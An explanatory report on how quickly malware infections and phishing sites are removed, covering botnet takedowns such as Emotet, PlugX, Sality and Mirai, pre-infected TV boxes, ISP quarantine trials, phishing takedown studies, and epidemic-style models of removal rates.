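Two operations in 2026 left most of the infected PCs still infected. Sality is a botnet from 2003 whose bots pass orders to each other without a central server. Every 40 minutes, each bot checks whether the other machines on its contact list are still online. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security firm and its partners used these checks to replace the contacts with sinkholes, which cut off the operator on 31 August. But the malware still runs on the infected machines, and it spreads without orders by attaching itself to program files. The operation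 stopped Sality from delivering new malware, but it removed no infections and probably did little to reduce Sality's own β.

In November, police removed Gootloader, malware that gives ransomware gangs access to computers, from servers that included hacked WordPress sites. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is helping internet providers and response teams find and clean the remaining infected systems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). The department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says the foundation is doing the same for Sality.

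| Operation | Known infections | Malware deleted from | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million computers over nine months | Between 50,000 and a million computers | Three months from takeover to uninstall | Malware that Emotet had installed |
| PlugX, ten countries, 2024 | 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day worldwide | Computers at 5,539 addresses | About five months | Most countries, offline computers, unplugged USB drives |
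| PlugX, United States, 2024–25 | Not given | About 4,258 computers and networks | August to early January | Offline computers, unplugged USB drives |
| Sality, 2026 | Over 15,000 computers | None | – | Malware on all of them |
| Gootloader, 2026 | At least 25,000 computers since 2018 | Over 100 servers | Not given | PCs awaiting cleanup by others |

SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers infected with Emotet at roughly one million. That is about 20 times the "more than 50,000" systems that the German police said in mid-April they had redirected to their own servers. The 1.6 million figure counts all computers infected over time, including those that owners had cleaned before the police arrived. Estimates of the share cleaned therefore depend heavily on which of these numbers are used.

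The sinkhole sent PlugX deletion commands to 5,539 addresses, about 6% of the number that contacted it each day. Over five months, that adds roughly 0.14 per year to the botnet's worldwide removal rate, compared with Conficker's median decline of 0.47 per year. This estimate could be well off in either direction, because PlugX sends no identifier and addresses are a poor substitute for one. The sinkhole sent almost 11 commands per address, which suggests that many addresses were shared by several computers or that computers were reinfected from USB drives.

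Sekoia said the total was small because the countries that asked for disinfection were not the most infected ones, and some of them approved only particular networks or addresses (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024).

### Legal and practical limits

Legal limits restricted the PlugX operation far more than technical ones did. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, Sekoia took one week to build the website through which countries could order deletions. Thirty-four countries asked for records of their infected networks and 22 were interested in deleting the malware, but only ten deleted it. Sekoia left the decision to national authorities because it was unsure whether it could lawfully change other people's computers. The FBI faced a similar problem with Emotet. The affidavit in that case stresses that foreign officers, not FBI agents,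 replaced the file on a server abroad.

Critics object that these operations alter people's computers without their consent. The Stack noted that owners did not know the FBI was accessing their devices to delete PlugX. The Justice Department says that a court approved each stage, and that the FBI had tested the commands and found they did not affect normal functions or collect the contents of files. The FBI is notifying owners through their internet providers. Most owners did not know about the infection either, so requiring their consent first would have left much of the malware in place.

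Aimé and Meslay add that an abandoned botnet is still dangerous, because anyone else could have bought the same address for $7 and taken control of the computers. This is a good reason to act, but the same reply works on every infected workstation, so a faulty command could damage thousands of them before anyone noticed.

Remote deletion also works only if the malware accepts commands from defenders. PlugX was easy to command because part of its encryption key is written into the malware and whoever runs the server supplies the rest. Sality checks each new program for its operator's cryptographic signature, which may be why defenders isolated its bots instead of sending them an uninstaller. Deletion also does not fix the weakness that let the malware in. The Justice Department advised owners of cleaned computers to use antivirus software and install updates to prevent reinfection.

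In a model, a mass deletion is a sudden drop in I, the number of infected machines, and its value depends on whether infections would otherwise have grown or declined. Suppose police delete malware from 90% of infected machines in one day. If infections are growing at 0.4 per day, the number returns to its earlier level in less than six days. If they are declining at Conficker's median rate, the same reduction would have taken almost five years without the operation.

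## Devices that are never patched

Windows Update gave PC owners an automatic way to get patches and malware cleanup. Many routers, cameras, video recorders and TV boxes have no equivalent, so their patching rate ρ can stay at zero for as long as they are in use. Their infections end when somebody restarts, resets, unplugs or replaces the device. An internet provider can also block an infected device to stop it from infecting others.

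### Why no fix arrives

Automatic updates are hard to build into a cheap device. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a study by Antonakakis, April and colleagues of Mirai's first seven months from August 2016, points out that the manufacturer has to be able to replace core software safely, undo a failed update and sign every release cryptographically. The original Mirai didn't need a software flaw, because it tried logins from a list of 62 username and password pairs, many of them factory settings. The remedy was a new password rather than a patch, and a person had to set it.

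Even manufacturers that issue updates eventually stop. Antonakakis and colleagues warn that this can leave hundreds of thousands of working devices without support, much as happened to PCs running Windows XP. Attackers look for such devices quickly. *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the botnet, JDY, now searches for machines with a new flaw within hours of its disclosure.

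Owners often don't know their devices are infected, as Bouwmeester, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues note in their study of people trying to clean them. No public record links a camera to its owner, and the manufacturer usually has no way to contact that person. An internet provider can contact the customer, but it typically can tell only that something on the customer's connection is infected, not which device.

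Some TV boxes are infected before anyone buys them. Google concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, had built a backdoor called XCPE into its boxes' system software. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) explains that if the owner deletes the backdoor, the box reinstalls it from a protected part of its storage at the next restart. If Google is right, owners also can't rely on Videostrong's updates to remove it.

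### Turning a device's lifetime into a rate

If an infection ends only when the owner gets rid of the device, γ equals the retirement rate, μ (mu). If that rate is constant, it is one divided by the mean lifetime. An illustrative mean lifetime of six years (313 weeks) gives a μ of 0.0032 per week and a half-life of 4.2 years. This rate is about a third of the median rate at which Conficker infections declined. A mean lifetime of three years would give 0.0064 per week, and ten years would give 0.0019.

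The retirement rate is unlikely to be constant, since people rarely throw away a new router. Suppose instead that every device lasts exactly six years and that the infected ones are evenly spread in age. The number infected then falls in a straight line to zero after six years, whereas a constant rate leaves 37% infected. In the first year, the number falls by 17% with the fixed lifespan and 15% with the constant rate. A constant rate is therefore a fair approximation over a year or two, but over a decade it overestimates how many devices remain infected.

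Infected devices may also stay in use longer than the average device. Owners of PCs infected with Conficker seem to have replaced them later than other people replaced theirs. If the same is true of cameras and routers, μ is lower for infected devices than sales figures suggest. A device that someone sells or gives away also stays infected if the new owner plugs it in.

### New devices refill the susceptible group

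People keep buying vulnerable devices while old ones wear out. If Λ (capital lambda) new vulnerable devices come online per unit of time, the equations become

dS/dt = Λ − βSI/N − μS

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

Here γ includes the retirement rate μ and anything else that ends infections. Assume that a device which loses its infection in some other way, for example because the owner changes the password, stays protected until it retires. The total number of devices then settles at N = Λ/μ. If R0 = β/γ is above 1, the number infected settles at

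I = (μN/γ)(1 − 1/R0)

In a population of a million devices with a mean life of six years, all vulnerable when sold, about 3,200 new ones come online each week. If the transmission rate β is 0.5 per week and infections end only when devices are retired, the number infected settles at about 994,000. If owners also secure infected devices at a rate of 0.1 per week, it settles at about 24,600. This modest rate cuts infections by more than 97%, but it never eliminates them while new vulnerable devices keep coming online.

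Ending the sale of vulnerable devices works slowly. If every device sold from today were safe, the vulnerable share would shrink only as old devices retired. With the faster removal in the example, R0 is 4.8, so a new outbreak can start as long as more than 21% of devices are vulnerable. The vulnerable share would take nine and a half years to fall to that level.

### Rules on update support

Several governments now regulate the security of connected devices. *Am I Infected?* mentions laws in Britain and the European Union and a labelling scheme in the United States. Britain bans default passwords that are the same on every unit, which would have stopped the original Mirai, and requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally requires at least five years of security updates. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that US senators proposed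 minimum standards in 2017, but only for devices the government buys.

How much it would help to require five years of support depends on how long devices stay in use and how much that varies. If every device lasts exactly six years, 17% of those in use at any time are past the end of support. If devices retire at a constant rate with the same six-year mean, 43% are past it, because some last far longer than average. An outbreak with an R0 of 5 can grow when more than 20% of devices are unpatched. So if every supported device installed its updates at once, the requirement would prevent the outbreak in the first case but not in the second.

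### Mirai's rise and decline

Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues tracked it with a network telescope of 4.7 million unused addresses. To limit double counting when devices changed addresses, they counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour. The telescope recorded 55.4 million addresses in total, but the hourly count never rose much above 600,000.

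In September 2016 the number of infected devices was between 200,000 and 300,000. It jumped to 600,000 at the end of November, when a new variant began to exploit a flaw in the remote-management system of home routers. Many of the new victims were customers of European providers, including Deutsche Telekom, which automatically updated its customers' routers soon after the attack. By 10 December, the European networks that had newly appeared among the most infected had fallen back down the list. The decline was not immediate, perhaps because the routers had to restart before the patch took effect.

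The older infections, mostly in South America and Southeast Asia, declined more slowly. The total fell from about 300,000 on 21 September 2016 to about 100,000 at the end of February 2017, a half-life of roughly 14 weeks. Retirement at the six-year rate would have removed only 7% of infections over the same period.

Three networks account for 30% of the total decrease. Telefónica Colombia lost 38,589 bots, or 98.5% of its infections, with a half-life of under four weeks. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some network operators took action. If so, removal again depended on a few decisions that each affected many devices, as when hosting companies patched Heartbleed. But as with Code Red, part of the drop may come from filters that hid infected devices from the telescope.

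Later counts by the security ratings firm SecurityScorecard also show a decline. The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017) reports that the firm found 34,062 infected addresses between July and September 2017, down from 184,258 in an earlier count. These are totals of addresses, so they are a much weaker guide to the number of devices than the hourly counts.

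Griffioen, in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, drew on 300 million attempts to break into 7,500 decoy devices and reached a surprising conclusion. Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators did not keep infecting devices themselves. In the equations, this means that βS/N is below γ and that an extra term, ε (epsilon), supplies new infections from outside:

dI/dt = ε + (βS/N − γ)I

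The number infected then settles at ε/(γ − βS/N). If γ is 0.25 per day, βS/N is 0.20 per day and operators infect ε = 5,000 devices a day, the botnet levels off at 100,000 devices. If the operators' servers are shut down, it shrinks with a half-life of 14 days without anyone having to work on the cameras.

This is consistent with Mirai's early growth, when infections doubled about every 75 minutes, because nearly every vulnerable device was available in August 2016. After the source code became public that September, dozens of variants competed for the same devices, and Mirai shuts down the login services through which a rival could enter. That lowers S for any single variant. It also means that when one botnet shrinks, another may simply be growing in its place.

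Mirai's code is still in use. Censys, citing Cloudflare, reports that traffic from Mirai-based botnets was the third most common type of network-layer attack in early 2025. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a descendant from August 2026.

### Quarantine, email and no notice

Consumer broadband networks contained 87.6% of the Mirai addresses that Çetin and colleagues observed worldwide, so home internet providers are in the best position to speed up removal. The team tested this with one provider in a randomised trial between November 2017 and April 2018. The provider quarantined 40 infected customers, emailed another 40 and did not notify a control group of 43 for 14 days. Quarantined customers saw cleanup instructions and could release themselves by filling in a form about the cleanup steps they had taken, but they lost that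 option after two quarantines within 30 days.

The table also includes three groups that the researchers observed without random assignment.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, improved instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, standard instructions (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
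| Cheaper brand, no notice (not randomised) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice (not randomised) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The difference between quarantine and no notice is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). The result for email is less certain than it looks, because the groups were small. It is compatible with email raising the share of clean devices by about 20 percentage points or lowering it by 15. The researchers chose their group sizes on the assumption that cleanup times would have a standard deviation of about 11 hours, but in the control group it was 143 hours.

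Restarting a device clears Mirai, and business customers may restart theirs less often because they are more likely to leave equipment running. This could explain why their infections were removed more slowly. Their devices also differed, with more routers, security cameras and video-conferencing systems. Across the whole study, about half of the cameras and video recorders were still infected after 14 days, compared with a fifth of the routers and storage devices, but there were so few devices of each type that this difference could be due to chance.

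A model should apply the quarantine rate only to infected devices that appeared in the provider's feed, which missed most of those on the network. If quarantine reaches one infected device in ten, it raises the average removal rate over 14 days by less than a tenth.

### What owners do when they are told

Çetin and colleagues interviewed 76 of the customers the provider had notified, and 60 of them remembered reading the message. Of these, 23 had reset a device, 22 had changed a password and 22 had disconnected a device such as a camera or video recorder. Only one mentioned updating a device's software, so patching contributed almost nothing to removal, even among people who knew about the infection and tried to act.

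In the provider's records, about 42% of quarantined customers said they had disconnected something, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email. Of the 16 customers interviewed from the email group, six remembered reading the email. About a third of the quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on a PC, which does not remove malware from an infected camera. These customers were slower to remove the infection, but after two weeks around 90% had succeeded, about the same as the others.

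Quarantine is expensive for the provider. Nearly half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, 22 of the 137 said they could not work, and six threatened to cancel their contracts. Providers bear these costs while most of the benefit goes to the botnet's victims elsewhere, which gives most of them little reason to quarantine more customers.

The Japanese testing service in *Am I Infected?* found both infected and vulnerable devices, and owners had more trouble fixing the vulnerable ones. Of 417 users notified of a vulnerable device, 151 retested and 75 had improved. That is 18% of those notified and half of those who retested, compared with 88% of retested users with infections. The service could only advise owners of unsupported devices to buy new ones, and some users said cost was an obstacle. In a survey of users without a confirmed fix, 56% said they had tried to do something.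 Of those who hadn't tried, 30% said they did not know how.

### The TV-box botnets of 2026

Many recent device botnets make money by renting out their victims' internet connections through "residential proxy" services, which let customers send traffic that appears to come from an ordinary home. In late 2025 and January 2026, a botnet called Kimwolf exploited a weakness in these services to reach other devices on the same home networks as the proxies. Routers normally shield those devices from the internet. Kimwolf infected millions of Android TV boxes almost overnight, according to Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*.

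The research firm Synthient published its findings on Kimwolf in January, and dozens of proxy companies then closed the hole. Krebs reports that this helped break Kimwolf into much smaller botnets, whose attacks were easier for network operators to handle. Closing the hole blocked a route of infection, which lowers β, but it did not clean the boxes that were already infected.

At the end of March, police in several countries acted against Kimwolf and Aisuru, another of the largest botnets. More than two months later, CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported no improvement in DDoS attacks on Russian targets. This suggests that other botnets quickly replaced these two. But attack traffic is a poor measure of how many devices remain infected, and the report relies on StormWall, a company that sells protection against such attacks.

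In July the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy company they accused of running Popa, a botnet of TV boxes. Variants of Mirai had also infected devices in that network, according to *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026). Boxes with the XCPE backdoor had routinely downloaded software from NetNut and several of its competitors. On those boxes, the seizure could cut off NetNut's service but leave the backdoor and the other proxy services in place.

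Google and its partners took down XCPE itself in late October. The botnet contained more than 1.3 million TV boxes, a number that Synthient's founder called "highly conservative". Google used legal action to disable the servers and domains that controlled the boxes, banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices, and closed the gap in its tests that had let the backdoor through. The boxes no longer receive commands, but the backdoor is still in their system software.

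Because XCPE came with the box, it could grow without spreading from one device to another. If Λᵢ infected boxes come online per unit of time and β is zero, the number infected settles at

I = Λᵢ/γ

If infected boxes last six years on average and nothing else removes them from the botnet, sales of about 4,200 a week would sustain a botnet of 1.3 million. Reducing R0 below a threshold would not eliminate this botnet, because sales would sustain it even with an R0 of zero. If sales stopped, 1.1 million of the boxes would still contain the backdoor after a year, and half of the original 1.3 million would after 4.2 years.

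Google also expects the takedown to cut off at least ten million other devices, on which Videostrong's criminal customers had installed their own software. This number is much larger than 1.3 million because the customers have other ways of distributing their software, which may also let some of those customers regain access without Videostrong's help.

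## How fast phishing sites and malicious servers are taken down

Google had to take legal action to disable the servers that controlled Videostrong's TV boxes, but most takedowns are much smaller. Someone reports a web page that imitates a bank, and the company that hosts the page or sold its domain name removes it, often within a day. The takedown rate τ is much easier to measure than the rate at which people clean PCs or cameras, because researchers can visit a reported site every half hour until it stops responding.

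### From the first report to the next site

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, describe how phishing sites are usually removed. An attacker puts a fake page online and emails links to it. A recipient reports the link, or a spam filter flags it. The report goes to the imitated company or to a clearing house such as PhishTank, where volunteers check whether the page is fraudulent. The company, or a specialist firm it hires, then writes to whoever can remove the page. This is the service's operator if the page is on free web space, or the internet provider or hosting company if it is on a hacked computer. If the attacker bought a domain name for the purpose, the registrar that sold the name can suspend it.

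The recipient of a report has to decide whether it is right and what to do about it. A registrar can delete a domain or suspend it so that browsers no longer find its server (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025, *INFERMAL*). If the site is legitimate but has been hacked, either step would also take the owner's business offline, so the host or the owner has to delete the fraudulent page instead. Attackers may return if nobody fixes the weakness that let them in.

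A site can stay reachable after its domain name is suspended because internet providers keep copies of recent lookups. In 2007, their customers could often still reach the site for most of a day after the suspension. By then the attacker may already be sending out links to a new site.

### What each study timed

Moore and Clayton tested phishing sites twice an hour over eight weeks in early 2007, measuring each site's lifetime from the first report to PhishTank. The 1,695 ordinary sites in their sample lasted 62 hours on average, but the median was only 20 hours, and one site stayed up for over 17 weeks. If sites had been removed at a constant rate, a median of 20 hours would imply a mean of 28, so the slow minority more than doubled the mean. The sample excludes sites that were gone by the first check, which makes the mean too long, but the lifetimes exclude the hours before the first report,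 which makes it too short.

In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured when victims visited phishing sites relative to when the sites were detected. Many phishing pages load images from the company they imitate, so that company's logs record the visitors. The team used a year of logs from a large financial firm, covering 404,628 phishing URLs and about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at that firm. On average, the first victim arrived almost nine hours before the site was detected and the last arrived about twelve hours after, a span of 21 hours. By the time of detection, 63% of the victims had already visited, so removing every site at that moment would have spared only the other 37%.

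A phishing page can stay up after victims stop coming, so the 21-hour average does not measure how long a site lasts. Browser warnings cut the success rate of attacks by more than half within two hours of detection. The average also obscures a few very large campaigns. The top 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and the largest ran for 259 days on a hacked domain. Another of the ten largest had nearly 50,000 visits in one day, so even a takedown within a day would have come too late for many of those visitors.

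Three newer studies measure from when a phishing site appears on a blocklist. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 URLs every 30 minutes. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, followed 690,502 domains and recorded when each disappeared from the published lists of active domains. Nosyk and colleagues timed the suspension of domains that criminals had registered for phishing.

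| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton, ordinary sites | First report to PhishTank | Page gone or changed | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Oest and colleagues | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | 21 hours | not given |
| Lee and colleagues | Blocklisting | Three failed checks in a row | 54 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Lim and colleagues | Blocklisting | Domain leaves the published list | 11.5 days | not given |
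| Nosyk and colleagues | Blocklisting | Domain suspended | 61 minutes | not given |

The last three means range from an hour to more than eleven days, although all three are measured from about the same event. Lim and colleagues' figure is long partly because a host can delete a fraudulent page while its domain stays registered. Nosyk and colleagues' figure is short partly because they kept only domains suspended within a month, which is the same error as dropping machines that nobody cleaned before a study ended. They also counted domains already suspended at the first check as very short-lived, whereas Moore and Clayton excluded such sites.

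Lim and colleagues also measured the time from registration to detection. The median was 16 days for domains that criminals had registered themselves and 86 days for hacked sites. Both are poor measures of how long victims were at risk, because an attacker can hold a domain for weeks before using it, and the legitimate owner of a hacked site may have registered the name years before the attack.

Lee and colleagues' median is 72% lower than Moore and Clayton's, but their mean is only 12% lower. Defenders seem to have become much faster at removing the typical site but hardly any faster at removing the longest-lived ones. The comparison is rough because the older study merged duplicate reports of the same site, while the newer one counted URLs. The newer mean is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues report 54 hours, but their separate means for URLs that Google's browser blocklist had and hadn't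 caught average out to about 40 hours. A mean of 54 hours gives a removal rate of 0.44 per day, and 40 hours gives 0.6. Converting the median to a rate, assuming the rate is constant, would give 3.0 per day.

A phishing site can disappear without being taken down. Among 90,356 domains aimed at the ten most imitated brands, Lee and colleagues found that 67% ended with a name that no longer led to a server and 27% with a missing page, but attackers sometimes delete their own pages. Phishing sites also often show an error message to suspected security scanners. Bunton (2026), in a presentation for the NetBeacon Institute, which tracks how registrars respond to abuse, lists similar problems. For example, a refused connection may mean that the host suspended the account or only that the site blocks the observer's country. As of June 2026, the institute had not yet published median takedown times.

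### Sites built to survive takedown

About half of the phishing reports that Moore and Clayton collected were about one group, the rock-phish gang. The gang bought domain names that did not resemble any bank's and pointed them at a pool of hacked machines. Those machines relayed visitors to hidden servers, which held up to 20 fake bank sites at a time. When an internet provider disconnected one machine, the domains switched to another. In early 2007 the gang also began using fast flux, in which a domain points to five machines for a short while and then to five others.

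| What Moore and Clayton tracked | Number | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing sites | 1,695 | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Rock-phish domains | 421 | 95 hours | 55 hours |
| Machines behind rock-phish domains | 125 | 172 hours | 26 hours |
| Fast-flux domains | 57 | 196 hours | 111 hours |
| Machines behind fast-flux domains | 4,287 | 139 hours | 18 hours |

Half of the fast-flux machines were gone within 18 hours, but the typical domain lasted six times as long. Disconnecting individual machines had little effect because the gang had thousands of them. Suspending the domains worked better, but registrars could not easily see what was wrong with a meaningless name. Registrars and internet providers also did not coordinate. The number of rock-phish domains removed on a given day was barely correlated (0.14) with the number of machines removed.

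Lee and colleagues conclude that a newer technique, changing a page's appearance, helps a site evade detection. Sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with under two hours for sites that changed once. But the study's crawler visited every 30 minutes, so it needed at least two days to record 100 changes and could record only a few on a site that vanished after two hours. Long-lived sites would therefore show more changes even if the changes did nothing to protect them.

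### Whether reports speed up removal

Takedown firms said they removed phishing sites within a few hours, while Moore and Clayton measured averages of a few days. Clayton's Light Blue Touchpaper post *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* attributes much of the gap to firms not sharing their lists of phishing sites with each other. Moore persuaded two of the larger firms to let him compare their lists. More than a third of all pages imitating banks were unknown to the firm the bank was paying to remove them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*.

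CircleID (2008) reported that sites stayed up about five days longer when the responsible firm did not know of them, and two days longer when it learned of them late. The Harvard Magazine article says firms typically take 24 hours to remove a page once they know about it. If a third of pages last five days longer than that, the mean is 64 hours, close to the 62 hours Moore and Clayton measured the year before. The samples differ, so the match is partly luck, but sites the responsible firm did not know of could account for most of the long tail of site lifetimes.

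In a 2011 experiment, Vasek and Moore (2012, *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*) tested how reports affect hacked and malicious websites that distribute malware. They sent notices about some of the sites that volunteers had reported over two months, and compared them with sites for which they sent no notices.

| Share of sites clean | Detailed notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 32% | 13% |
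| After 16 days | 62% | 45% |

Nearly all of the benefit of notices came on the first day, when a notice multiplied the removal rate by 2.8. Of the sites still infected after that day, 44% of those with a notice and 37% of those without one were clean by day 16. A model that applied the first-day factor to the whole period would predict that 81% of the notified sites were clean after 16 days, but the actual figure was 62%.

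Detailed notices increased cleanup, but a notice with only a minimal description of the malware worked about as well as none, and a second notice from another source added nothing. A later randomised trial, *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, sent reports about websites infected with Asprox malware in the name of an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports again increased cleanup, but the sender's reputation made no detectable difference.

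Reports do much less when the recipient already has the information. Nosyk and colleagues reported 768 phishing domains to their registrars. These domains lasted 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for the ones they did not report. The registrars probably subscribed to the same blocklists the researchers used, or had heard about the domains from someone else. A report can therefore nearly triple the removal rate for a day or have no effect, depending on what the recipient already knew.

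### Malware files and command servers

Malicious servers that do not imitate a bank tend to last much longer. Based on the figures from Vasek and Moore's experiment, half of the malware-distributing websites without a notice would still be infected after about 19 days. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked PDF files that lure readers to malicious pages. The PDFs stayed up longest, for an average of six months, on object storage, the cheap bulk storage that cloud companies rent out.

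*Lifting The Grey Curtain* (2021), a study of the servers that criminal Android apps contact, gives the closest figures for command servers. The servers lasted 110 days on average, counted from the day the app was last packaged. That mean is too low, because 33% of the domains were still active when monitoring ended and the study counted them as ending that day. If the removal rate is constant, dividing 110 days by the 67% that did go offline gives a mean of about 164 days, or a τ of 0.006 per day, which is around 70 times slower than the rate for phishing URLs. The packaging date is only a guess at when each server began operating, so the true mean could be longer still.

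A phishing site must be visible to thousands of strangers, any of whom may report it, whereas only infected devices contact a command server. A command server's location can also be hard to find. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) notes that many malicious sites use a reverse proxy, a service that receives visitors on a site's behalf and hides the address of the site's server. Cloudflare, which offers such a service, was among the ten most abused networks for phishing, spam, malware and botnet command servers alike. Anyone who wants the server itself removed must first get the proxy company to reveal where it is.

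### Who has a reason to act

The fast-flux network's phishing domains imitated banks, which pay for takedowns, and lasted 196 hours on average. The same machines also hosted 15 domains that recruited "mules", people who pass on stolen money, often without knowing where it comes from. Those sites didn't name a bank, and they lasted 463 hours on average. The medians were much closer (111 hours for phishing and 135 for mule recruitment), so a few neglected sites account for most of the difference. Moore and Clayton also heard privately that banks tended to ignore rock-phish sites until their own brand appeared in the spam, even though each machine served fake pages for many banks.

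On five free hosting services, the mean lifetime of a phishing page ranged from 24 to 53 hours, compared with 62 hours for ordinary phishing sites. Moore and Clayton attribute the difference to money: a free service can delete a page at the first sign of fraud, while other hosts worry about cutting off a paying customer. Hosts also get faster with experience. One of the five, alice.it, removed nothing for about a month after phishing pages first appeared there in April 2007, then became much quicker. Registrars of Hong Kong and Chinese domains were also slow at first and then sped up.

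*Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* describes how hosts and site owners mostly act on reports voluntarily, so a host that ignores them often faces no penalty. Registrars have somewhat less freedom because, since April 2024, their contracts with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, have required them to act against abuse under general endings such as .com. The contracts do not cover country endings such as .de, where local rules apply. NiceNIC (2026), a registrar, says that in April 2026 it suspended 79% of the 10,314 domains named in complaints, with an average response time of two days. These are the company's own figures, and a response may not be a suspension. They still suggest that a takedown model should allow for a share of sites that the registrar never removes.

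Foreign hosts are harder to deal with because takedown firms may lack the language skills or contacts with the local police. But foreign jurisdiction cannot explain most long-lived sites if the complaints come from the United States. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) found that US-based companies host over half of all phishing sites. Some offshore resellers claim to rent space from large, well-known providers, so the company that owns a server may be in a different country from the one that rents it to the attacker.

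### Why campaigns outlive their sites

In a steady state, the number of sites online follows from how fast attackers create them and how long each one lasts:

sites live at once = creation rate × mean lifetime

The same balance keeps a botnet of factory-infected TV boxes at a constant size. It also fits the data on the rock-phish gang well. The gang used 421 domains in eight weeks, or 7.5 a day, and each lasted 3.9 days on average, which gives about 30 live domains at a time. The actual number ranged from 1 to 75, apart from one occasion when it fell to zero.

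The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many phishing sites were online at any moment in 2026. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counts 1,450,117 phishing attacks from May to July, or nearly 15,800 a day. Adding the nine hours before detection to Lee and colleagues' mean of 54 hours gives a mean lifetime of 2.6 days, and so about 41,000 sites online. Their other possible mean, 40 hours, gives about 32,000. Attackers had created about 11,600 sites a day in the previous three months, so defenders would have had to cut the mean lifetime by 27% in one quarter to keep the number online from rising.

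Whether faster takedown reduces the number of live sites depends on how the attacker responds. If the attacker creates sites at a fixed rate, halving their lifetime halves the number online. If the attacker replaces each site as soon as it disappears, the number online stays the same and only the attacker's costs rise. The rock-phish gang's machines were close to the second case, since the number added each day was strongly correlated with the number removed (0.74), perhaps because the gang had automated the replacement. The correlation was only 0.34 for domains, which cost money and which the gang seems to have bought by hand.

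Domains are now cheap enough to replace routinely. Nearly half of the malicious domains in Nosyk and colleagues' data cost $2 or less. The table shows the cost of keeping 30 domains online at that price.

| Mean lifetime of a domain | New domains per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 7.5 | $15 |
| 1 day | 30 | $60 |
| 1 hour | 720 | $1,440 |

Cutting the lifetime from four days to one costs the attacker $45 a day, which one successful theft could cover. A one-hour lifetime is a more serious obstacle, but mainly to attackers who register domains by hand. Nosyk and colleagues found about five times as many malicious domains at registrars that let customers register domains or open accounts automatically.

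They also found that the speed of suspension had almost no effect on which registrars attackers chose, and they suggest that even a short-lived site collects enough passwords to be worthwhile. The registrars they compared were all fairly quick, with median suspension times between a few minutes and four and a half hours, so the result is weak evidence of how attackers would treat a registrar that took weeks.

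The PDF campaigns lasted much longer than their individual files because attackers kept uploading new ones to the same hosts. The abuse of a typical hosting service lasted about nine months, and 1,818 domains received new files throughout the 13-month study. A model fitted to the lifetimes of individual files would far underestimate how long these campaigns lasted.

Defenders can take down many sites at once by removing a part the sites share. The rock-phish sites all failed together only once, when the machines that handled lookups for the gang's domains went down. Registrars could also check for other domains with the same account or payment details whenever they confirm a phishing case. This should work well because attackers buy 37% of phishing domains through bulk registration services, by Interisle's count. But a participant on an ICANN mailing list estimated that at five minutes per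 case, a registrar with 100,000 confirmed cases would need 8,333 hours, roughly a year's work for four people.

Defenders can also lower the creation rate. Nosyk and colleagues found 63% fewer malicious domains where registration was subject to strict conditions, such as a local address or proof of identity, and 70% fewer where the registrar checked a customer's email address or phone number before the sale. These are correlations, and some attackers may have gone to a less strict registrar instead. If the checks account for even half of the difference, they would reduce the number of live sites by about a third, as much as cutting the mean lifetime from 54 hours to 36.

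## Choosing a distribution when removal times vary widely

Survival curves for patching, cleanup and phishing takedowns often flatten, so a modeller has to replace the single removal rate γ with a distribution of removal times. The choice of distribution matters most for the slowest removals, which are few and which studies rarely follow to the end.

### Two reasons why a curve flattens

Each machine's hazard may fall with time. An owner who ignores a warning on the first day may forget about it, and is then less likely to act on day 20 than on day 2. Alternatively, each machine's hazard may be constant but differ from one machine to another. Machines with attentive owners then leave the infected group first, and neglected machines make up a growing share of those still infected.

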